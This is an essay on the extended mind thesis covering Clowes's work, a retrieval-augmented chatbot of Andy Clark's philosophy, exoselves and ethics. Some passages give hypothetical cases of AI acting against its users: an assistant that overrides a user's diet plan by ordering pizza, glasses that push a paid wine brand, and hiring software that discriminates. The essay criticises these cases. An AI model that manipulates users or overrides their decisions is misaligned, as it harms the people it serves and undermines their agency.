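They conclude that transparency is neither necessary nor sufficient, but think it helps explain why the Otto story is persuasive. When Otto uses his notebook as smoothly as other people use their memories, it becomes natural to say that he knows the address.

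In *Phenomenal transparency and the boundary of cognition*, Naeem defends the transparency requirement against critics who had relied on counterexamples. Tetris players, for instance, look straight at the shapes they are turning, yet turning them is a standard example of extended thinking. Naeem replies that noticing a thing is different from needing to notice it in order to use it. A scientist who watches scans of her own brain on a monitor is attending to her brain, but she doesn't have to attend to it in order to think with it.

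This deals with many of the counterexamples, but the argument about mechanisms doesn't rely on any. A defender of transparency would do better to challenge the last step of that argument. Unlike a star, Otto has a point of view, so being part of *his* mind may take more than being part of a mechanism that produces his behaviour. Naeem's paper suggests something like this when it ties transparency to the boundary between a subject and the world. Smart and colleagues would then have to explain what makes a mechanism Otto's without mentioning how things seem to him. Clowes's condition of epistemic possession might let them do this, since it is about what Otto can control.

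### Digital Andy

If a tool can be part of a thinking system whatever the user experiences, the same question arises for a system that may experience nothing. Smart, Clowes and Clark (2025), in *ChatGPT, extended*, ask it about Digital Andy, a chatbot that answers questions about Clark's philosophy. Another group had already made a chatbot of Daniel Dennett by fine-tuning GPT-3 on his writings, which changes the numbers inside the model. Digital Andy leaves the model alone and relies on retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which supplies a language model with passages from an outside store before it answers. It works like this:

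1. The store holds the text of 58 of Clark's publications, nearly 980,000 words in all.
2. Software divides this text in two alternative ways, into 7,931 paragraph chunks or 1,086 longer section chunks.
3. A second model converts each chunk into a list of 1,536 numbers, in such a way that passages with similar meanings get similar lists.
4. When someone types a question, an app converts it into a list of the same kind. It then finds the chunks whose lists are closest, by adding up the squared differences between the numbers. It fetches 20 paragraphs or five sections.
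5. The app sends the model a prompt containing these chunks, the question and an instruction to use the chunks in answering. It also tells the model to impersonate Clark.

In December 2023 the team put 20 questions to the system, using GPT-3.5 in four conditions. Two used retrieval, one with paragraphs and one with sections. The other two had no retrieval. In one of these, the model had only the standard instruction to be a helpful assistant, and in the other it had the instruction to impersonate Clark.

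The plain model did badly. Asked who Otto was, it answered that Otto is a Germanic name, and it was unfamiliar with "wideware", a term of Clark's. Both retrieval versions got these right and gave similar answers to the 20 questions, but they differed on a further question about Clark's cat, Lolo. The version that retrieved paragraphs found a passage mentioning Lolo in a 2003 book, but the one that retrieved sections failed to identify that Clark had a cat, apparently because one mention has little effect on the numbers that represent a long passage.

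In the fourth condition, the model received only the instruction to impersonate Clark. Surprisingly, it also answered the questions about Otto and wideware correctly, and some of its answers were nearly as good as those with retrieval. It must have learned about Clark's work in training.

These comparisons are informal, since the team judged the answers themselves and took only the first answer to each question. The results show that retrieval can supply a missing fact, but they are too limited to measure how much it improves the answers. According to the paper's statement of contributions, Smart built the system, Clowes tested and evaluated it, and Clark reviewed and edited the paper.

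### The redundancy problem

The fourth condition complicates the comparison with Otto. He needs his notebook because the address isn't in his head, whereas much of what Digital Andy looks up is already in the model. Smart and colleagues call this the redundancy problem.

They answer it by giving Inga a notebook too. She could remember the address, but she looks it up, and the entry guides her just as Otto's guides him. It would be strange to count Otto's notebook as part of his thinking, but not Inga's as part of hers, just because she could have relied on memory. Similarly, many people who work out 777 × 999 on paper could have done it in their heads. If working on paper is ever extended thinking, that unused ability doesn't change this.

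This is a good answer as long as the model uses what it retrieves. If Inga looked at her notebook and then ignored it, the notebook wouldn't help explain where she went. Smart and colleagues offer two pieces of evidence that the model uses the retrieved passages. It sometimes mentions "retrieved information" despite instructions in the prompt not to, and its answers change with retrieval. For example, one of the 20 questions concerned the Dark Room Problem, the puzzle of why creatures whose brains work to minimise surprise don't just sit in a dark room. The model connected this problem with predictive processing only with retrieval.

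The Lolo example is better evidence than either of these, because the model did not recognise that Clark had a cat until it received the right paragraph. An even better test would be to plant a false name for the cat in the store and see whether the model repeated it.

### The agency problem

The paper concludes that Digital Andy is not an extended system because of the agency problem. Otto decides to open his notebook, but the model in Digital Andy plays no part in starting the search. The app does the searching and gives the model the results.

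Smart and colleagues consider a version of the story in which George looks things up for Otto. If George acts on Otto's request, or monitors what Otto needs, perhaps Otto's mind still extends to the notebook. But the app doesn't work for the model in this way. It receives the question, calls the model when it needs an answer, and delivers the result. One could just as well say that the model is part of the app's extended processing.

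The argument depends on what "Digital Andy" refers to, and the paper isn't consistent about this. Early on, the name refers to the model together with the retrieved information, but in the discussion of agency it refers to the model alone. If it also included the app and the database, the system would start its own searches, but the database would be an ordinary part of it, so there would be nothing outside for it to extend into.

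The three authors didn't all accept the argument either. In a footnote, they say that they disagree about how much the agency problem matters and that the text gives the view of the lead author, Smart. They don't say who disagreed, so it would be a mistake to cite the negative verdict as Clowes's position.

Smart and colleagues expected the problem to fade as models changed. They describe "active" RAG, in which the model searches only when the probabilities it assigns to the words of a draft answer suggest that the answer will be poor. People in the note-taking experiment did something similar when they turned to their notes because they doubted their memories. Smart and colleagues also mention "agentic" models, which search the web or use other software without being explicitly told to. Such models were fairly new in 2023 but are ordinary products as of late 2026.

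Smart and colleagues' objection that the model never starts the search doesn't apply to these systems. Their objection that the app stands between the model and the store still holds in a sense, because a model typically calls a tool by writing a request, which other software carries out before returning the result. But Otto's eyes and hands stand between his brain and his notebook, so this can hardly disqualify the model unless it disqualifies him too.

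Clowes's own condition from 2014 is harder to meet. A model that searches the open web is much like Otto with the shared map, since other people can change the pages and the model can't control those changes. A model that kept its own notes, checked them and corrected them would be more like Otto with his notebook.

Even that model might not have an extended *mind*. Smart and colleagues say that readers who doubt that language models think can speak of extended computation instead. They point out that other philosophers have applied the idea of extended mechanisms to the way bluefin tuna swim. Allowing for extended computation makes their claim easier to accept, but it also means a model could pass every test in the paper without having a mind to extend.

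### When the tool is an agent

A language model might also extend the mind of the person using it. Chalmers wrote in 2007 that parts of his phone "have become parts of me". He was more cautious in his 2024 keynote, "Does Generative AI Extend the Mind?". Robophilosophy's *Keynote by David Chalmers* quotes him as saying that as social AI systems become more agent-like, "they will decreasingly extend the mind".

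Given the agency problem, this means that a model that takes more initiative is more likely to count as having extensions of its own and less likely to count as an extension of its user. These views are compatible because the first is about what extends the model and the second is about what extends the user. Clowes's factor of autonomy suggests a reason for Chalmers's view, since a system that does more by itself leaves less under the user's control. In *Generative midtended cognition and Artificial Intelligence*, Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo (2024) reach a related conclusion, that working with generative AI is closer to dealing with another person than to using a notebook.

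However, one agent may still be able to become part of another's mind. Psychologists have found that couples often divide the work of remembering, and Clowes allows that relying on someone close and trusted could really extend a person's mind. He thinks the problem with cloud services is that their users have little control over them and limited grounds for trusting them.

Trust is also the difficulty in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026), which cites Smart, Clowes and Clark but reaches a conclusion less favourable to users. It argues that teams of people and AI go wrong mainly by accepting a model's output automatically. Someone who uses a model well therefore checks its output, and so fails the condition that Otto met by trusting his notebook. On this view, the model is not part of her mind, and she consults it as she might consult a colleague. A sufficiently reliable model could change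 that, since she would then be right to accept its answers unchecked. She might reasonably do so already for a museum's address, but not for a diagnosis.

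## Do the internet and AI strengthen or weaken a person's agency and sense of self?

Relying on a phone or a language model can change how well people concentrate, plan and understand themselves, whether or not the device counts as part of their minds. Popular writers have mostly been pessimistic about this. In 2010 the journalist Nicholas Carr argued that the internet gives people a "juggler's brain", which keeps switching between half-finished tasks. Clowes (2018), in *Immaterial engagement*, objects to the view of the mind behind such warnings, which he calls the "impact thesis". It treats cognitive abilities as internal to the head and technology as an outside force that usually damages them. He notes that one well-known review of the internet's effects on cognition uses the word "impact" at least 18 times.

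He replies that many of these abilities were never in the head alone. He draws on material engagement theory, which the archaeologist Lambros Malafouris developed to explain how people's skills grow out of handling things. Malafouris's main example is a potter at her wheel. Her fingers respond to how the clay moves, and the shape of the pot comes out of this interaction rather than from a design she finished in her mind beforehand.

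Clowes finds something similar in a person walking to a restaurant with Google Maps. The app often can't pinpoint her location, so she walks a little way up the road until it can, and she ignores an instruction if she knows better. This is a fairly limited skill, and she may be losing a better one, the ability to find her way without the phone. Material engagement theory gives good reason to think that tools help create human abilities, but not that each new tool leaves people with better abilities than the last.

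### Plans, policies and distraction

Clowes judges whether a tool helps by a standard he takes from the philosopher Michael Bratman. Bratman holds that people, unlike most animals, are "strong agents" who reflect on their motives, make plans and policies that organise what they do over time, and see themselves as lasting agents who begin and complete long projects. One of his favourite examples is an author writing a book. Clowes complains that Bratman leaves out the notes, drafts and marked-up pages that allow an author to maintain such a plan.

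He then describes StayFocusd, a browser extension he uses to count the minutes he spends on Facebook, the *Guardian* and other distractions, and to block them when he has used up the time he allowed himself that morning or the week before. Clowes regards it as part of his extended mechanism of self-control. A Fitbit, a wristband that counts steps, does a similar job for someone who has resolved to walk more. Kids Place, which he put on his six-year-old son's tablet, bans Minecraft before school and after 8.30 in the evening, but here Clowes sets the rules and his son only dimly knows what they are. Clowes hopes that restricting the boy's agency now will improve his self-control later.

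So the same kind of software can support or limit agency, depending on whose policy it enforces. This seems right, but it answers only part of Carr's complaint. Clowes needs StayFocusd largely because he can also open Facebook in the browser he works in. Carr could agree that people use the internet to repair some of the harm it does them.

Whether the internet harms its users is an empirical question. A 2009 study by Ophir and colleagues found that people who often used several media at once were worse at ignoring distractions. Clowes pointed out that distractible people may simply choose to multitask, and that some later studies did not reproduce the result.

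The evidence has since grown. For *A Review of the Negative Effects of Digital Technology on Cognition*, Žnidarič, Štrumbelj and Machidon (2026) gathered 565 empirical papers, and another 22 on AI. They looked only for harms, so they don't judge whether technology is bad for cognition on balance. They found a small but consistent association between media multitasking and everyday lapses of attention, and evidence that adolescents who multitask more report increasing attention problems over time. However, about three quarters of the 565 papers studied people at only one point in time, and in young children, attention problems may lead to more screen viewing as well as result from it.

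The most useful evidence for this dispute comes from interventions. Žnidarič and colleagues report that getting people to multitask less can improve their attention in the short term. This suggests that multitasking causes some of their attention problems, which Clowes doubted, and that these problems are at least partly reversible. Reversibility fits Clowes's view that distraction may be a passing feature of how people use the web better than it fits Carr's claim that the web rewires brains. Clowes also thought phones might encourage people to do one thing at a time, in one app, but the reviews that Žnidarič and colleagues cite link phone use to distraction, especially where notifications and habitual checking are frequent.

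The evidence on AI is much more limited. Žnidarič and colleagues hypothesize that AI erodes people's ability to create and to monitor their own thinking. All the AI studies they found collected data at a single point in time, although two also had parts that lasted some weeks.

### Does reading on a screen destroy deep reading?

Reading is a good test of the impact thesis, because learning to read certainly changes the brain. The psychologist Maryanne Wolf fears that digital media threaten "deep reading", slow, immersive reading in which the reader draws inferences, criticises, reflects and sometimes reaches an insight. In *Reading, New Media Technology and what they tell us about Social Cognition*, Clowes asks whether the brain's reading circuits are so fragile. He later developed this conference paper into a journal article on screen reading.

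He begins with a puzzle from the neuroscientist Stanislas Dehaene. Readers of every written language use a patch of the brain called the "letterbox" area to recognise characters, yet writing is far too recent for the area to have evolved for it. Dehaene's answer is neuronal recycling, in which learning to read converts an area that evolved for a similar task, perhaps recognising animal tracks. If a circuit could do only one job at a time, skimming web pages might take over the circuits for deep reading.

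Michael Anderson's massive redeployment hypothesis makes this less likely. Anderson found that many brain areas, including the letterbox area, take part in several operations, so a new use need not displace an old one. Clowes concludes that the same circuits may serve deep, shallow, literary and technical reading, though he admits that nobody has tested whether new uses weaken the core ability.

This addresses the idea that the brain lacks room for both kinds of reading, but not Wolf's worry about practice. She and Mirit Barzillai say that an expert reader performs the processes of deep reading in milliseconds, but that a young brain needs years to develop them. A child who spent those years skimming might never acquire the skill, even if her brain had room for it.

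Clowes is more convincing on the experiments. Carr relied on a study in which seventy people read Elizabeth Bowen's short story "The Demon Lover". Three quarters of those who read a hypertext version had difficulty following it, compared with one in ten of those who read a linear version. Clowes looked up the original paper and found that both groups had read the story on a screen, in the same order. One group clicked a link marked "Next" after each passage. The other chose among links on words such as "letter" and "her", all of which led to the same next passage. The study therefore shows that pointless choices confuse readers, but it did not compare screens with paper.

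He also cites a 2005 survey in which about 80 per cent of respondents said they did more browsing and scanning than ten years earlier, but 67 per cent said they read more overall. Many printed out the articles they wanted to read closely. Clowes takes this as an early sign of people using screens for scanning and paper for close reading. In a later article, he found little evidence that the brain changes behind reading depend on any one material. That is a reasonable conclusion about paper, but people can keep the ability to read deeply and use it less often.

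### Exoself or doppelganger?

These cases concern what a person can do, while Clowes (2020), in *The Internet Extended Person*, asks when online systems become part of who she is. He calls such a system an exoself, a term from Greg Egan's science-fiction novel *Permutation City*. A system can be part of someone's mind without being an exoself, because much of what goes on in a mind has little to do with who the person is.

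Clowes describes three ways a system might qualify and illustrates them all with an imagined Lisbon tour guide, Talia. She remembers her life partly through the photos she posts and revisits, so they help make up the story she tells about herself. Her skill at finding scenic routes through traffic depends on maps she has customised over years. She also uses a Fitbit and calendars to set goals and keep to them. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's identity rests on her life story, her skills or her capacity to govern herself, and Clowes doesn't choose between them.

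He then imagines how this could go wrong. Cloud-Otto, an updated version of Otto, has an app called WeGo that holds a list of his ten favourite places in New York and directs him to each in turn. The company changes its service and emails him the new terms, which he doesn't read. The app now picks whichever attraction visitors rated highest that week. This is always the Empire State Building, so Cloud-Otto goes there every day.

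Otto trusts the app as much as before and uses it just as fluently, so by most of the usual tests it is still part of his mind. But he is now carrying out other people's preferences while believing that he is following his own. Clowes calls such a system a doppelganger, after the evil doubles of Gothic fiction. It seems to be part of a person but undermines her as an agent, even if nobody intended it to. Most people would notice if an app kept sending them to the Empire State Building, but real cases are more worrying because the changes are smaller and harder to notice.

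WeGo lacks "reflective transparency", the degree to which a system shows its user how it produces its results, or lets her find out. Clowes thinks that, in practice, such transparency usually means that she can customise the system and control what it shows her.

The profile behind Talia's Facebook newsfeed is a more realistic example. The company builds it from her personal details, her past clicks, data from other systems and the friends she pays attention to. Suppose she used to read a lot of celebrity gossip and has decided to stop. One can apply Clowes's account in three steps:

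1. The feed is how she keeps up with her friends and her city, so it has a place in her life story and could be part of an exoself.
2. The profile fits her closely, but she didn't make it. Clowes contrasts a cook who sharpens his knives to suit the way he works. The cook means to adapt his tools, whereas Talia may never have meant to teach the software anything.
3. If she can find the entry for gossip, delete it and see the feed change, then the profile serves her new plan. If she can't, her old clicks go on directing her attention after she has changed her mind.

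So the same profile could be an exoself or a doppelganger, depending largely on the controls. Even with good controls, she would not fully control it, because her friends' behaviour also affects what she sees.

Reflective transparency faces the same objection as epistemic possession, that people can't inspect their own brains either. Here Clowes replies that a person who stays alert can develop a feeling for how even an opaque system behaves, and adjust to it. This is a good reply, but it changes the requirement. Talia now needs to notice, and be able to respond, if the system starts to work differently, and she might manage that without knowing anything about the algorithm.

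Clowes says that which features of a tool matter depends on which account of the person one accepts, but reflective transparency comes from the third account, on which persons are beings who govern themselves. If a life story makes Talia who she is, an opaque feed that shapes her story could be part of her, much as an unreliable memory is. Clowes can call the feed a doppelganger only by giving self-government priority over the other two accounts, and he hasn't argued for that.

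### Seeing through and seeing into

Reflective transparency is easy to confuse with phenomenal transparency, in which a user stops noticing a tool while using it. "Varieties of Transparency", a 2023 paper by Clowes, Andrada and Smart, addresses this ambiguity. Its abstract on PhilPeople contrasts "seeing through" a device with "seeing into" it. Most people who call for more transparent AI want to see into it.

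When Talia reads her newsfeed, she notices her friends' lives and not the feed. This makes it harder for her to see how the feed works, because nothing prompts her to look. Clowes thinks she needs two kinds of transparency at different times, one that lets her use a tool without noticing it and one that lets her see how it works. She couldn't examine how her map app ranks streets while driving through Lisbon, but she should be able to do so in the evening.

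Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo draw on this point when they argue that a tool that feels more transparent isn't always better integrated with its user. They discuss a smart tennis racket that corrects the player's swing. She may feel completely absorbed in her game even though the racket is making some of the adjustments and she doesn't know which.

### If the phone is part of the mind, who may touch it?

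Clowes wrote *The Ethics of the Extended Mind*, a 2024 chapter, with Paul Smart and Richard Heersmink, a philosopher who works on memory and technology. The chapter covers mental privacy, manipulation and agency.

On privacy, they consider the proposal that only the person whose mind a resource extends should have access to it. To follow this rule, a cloud company would have to know which files are parts of its customers' minds. It would have to find out by watching how customers use their files, which is the kind of intrusion the rule is meant to prevent. Some resources also work better in public, such as Wikipedia, which is reliable partly because anyone can check it. Anonymising people's data doesn't solve the problem either, since a company could still train a system on the data and use that system to influence the same people's votes.

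If Otto's notebook is part of his mind, someone who secretly changes "53rd Street" to "43rd Street" in it has changed what he believes. But suppose a woman relies on an app for facts about basketball, and the manufacturer quietly fixes a bug that was giving her wrong answers. This also changes her beliefs without her consent, yet she would probably complain if the company didn't fix it. Clowes and colleagues therefore reject a blanket ban on making such changes without consent.

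Their main example on agency is an AI assistant that uses its user's past behaviour to predict what she wants. After she decides to go on a diet, it keeps showing her takeaway offers and even has a pizza delivered. They contrast this assistant with the self-tracking devices that Clowes had defended earlier.

The chapter also considers the ethics of the extended mind through consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics. These would probably highlight different aspects of the cases above. A consequentialist, who judges acts by their results, can easily justify the bug fix but may struggle to say what is wrong with reading Otto's files if he never finds out and it has no other effects. A deontologist can say that the snooper violates Otto's rights, but has to explain why the bug fix doesn't violate the basketball fan's. Virtue ethics seems best suited to the pizza case, because it is concerned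 with what sort of person the assistant is helping its user to become.

None of these judgements depends much on whether the device is part of the mind. Reading someone's diary is wrong even if a diary is only a book. Clowes and colleagues think the question matters more for responsibility. They imagine Janet, a recruiter who relies on AI software that turns out to discriminate. If the software is a tool, its developer seems to be to blame. If it is part of Janet's mind, her own cognitive system produced the biased decisions, so she seems to be to blame. But people are not to blame for everything their brains produce, and a developer who built a biased part of someone's mind would still bear much of the blame.

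Telakivi, Kokkonen and colleagues build on Clowes's work in *AI-Extended Moral Agency?* (2025). They argue that a person's agency can depend on a device whether the device is part of her thinking or only affects it from outside. Their example is Ilari, a young athlete with ADHD who sometimes bullies his teammates when he is anxious. A smartwatch detects the signs early and reminds him to calm down, and his behaviour improves. The authors argue that such devices can strengthen or weaken a user's standing as a moral agent, depending on how they affect the user's capacity to choose, deliberate and act on reasons. This also seems a better approach to Janet's case, where one would ask whether she could have noticed the bias and whether she could have overruled the software.

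### Ersatz others and half-formed intentions

Clowes's recent project extends these concerns to generative AI. According to IFILNOVA's *GENAI*, it aims to explore and safeguard the conditions for "optimal cognitive development" as people adopt tools such as ChatGPT. It also aims to examine how far AI should change our ideas of mind, creativity and agency, and to develop concepts that help people flourish. The project description doesn't define flourishing, so it doesn't yet provide a standard for judging whether a tool contributes to it.

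Clowes has also given talks on language models as "ersatz others". The programme for IFILNOVA's *GENAI 2024*, a workshop held in Lisbon in July 2024, lists his talk "Enhanced Confabulation, Ersatz Others and Being Someone". The programme for another IFILNOVA workshop, *Large Language Models, Artificial Others and Cognitive Flourishing*, lists "Ersatz Others and their Solicitations: Large Language Models as Friends and Significant Others". That workshop was about how people might live with language models that they treat as persons, particularly in intimate settings. The programmes give only the titles of his talks, not his arguments.

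Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo address a related problem in their theory of midtended cognition. In their opening example, which involves no AI, someone is saying that the philosopher Gilles Deleuze is inspiring but his writing is too... and can't find the word. A colleague suggests "abstruse", and the speaker accepts it and carries on. The opinion is still hers, although the colleague supplied part of it. Midtention occurs when a generative system's contributions become part of how a person intentionally makes something, and she keeps some sense of being its author.

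They distinguish this from conversation by how finely the person's and the system's contributions are mixed. Asking a chatbot for a whole email and then correcting it is still conversation, whereas accepting its suggestions word by word while writing is midtention. A second dimension is how much the system takes into account, which can range from the last word typed to everything the person has ever written.

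The definition depends heavily on the sense of authorship, which is not very reliable. Barandiaran and Pérez-Verdugo themselves say that people may adopt a suggestion because it is the word they were looking for, but also because they are lazy or fear their own word would be worse. They imagine a diner wearing AI glasses who is about to order "a fresh white wine, like..." when the glasses whisper a brand name. The wine suits her taste and the fish, and the winemaker has paid for the mention. She orders it and may well feel the choice was hers.

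This case is harder for Clowes's account than the Cloud-Otto case. Otto had already chosen his ten places, so he could discover the fault by comparing where he meant to go with where the app sent him. The diner had no particular wine in mind, so she has no earlier intention to check the suggestion against. Reflective transparency could help her by revealing the payment, but it couldn't show her what she would have ordered if the glasses hadn't suggested a wine.
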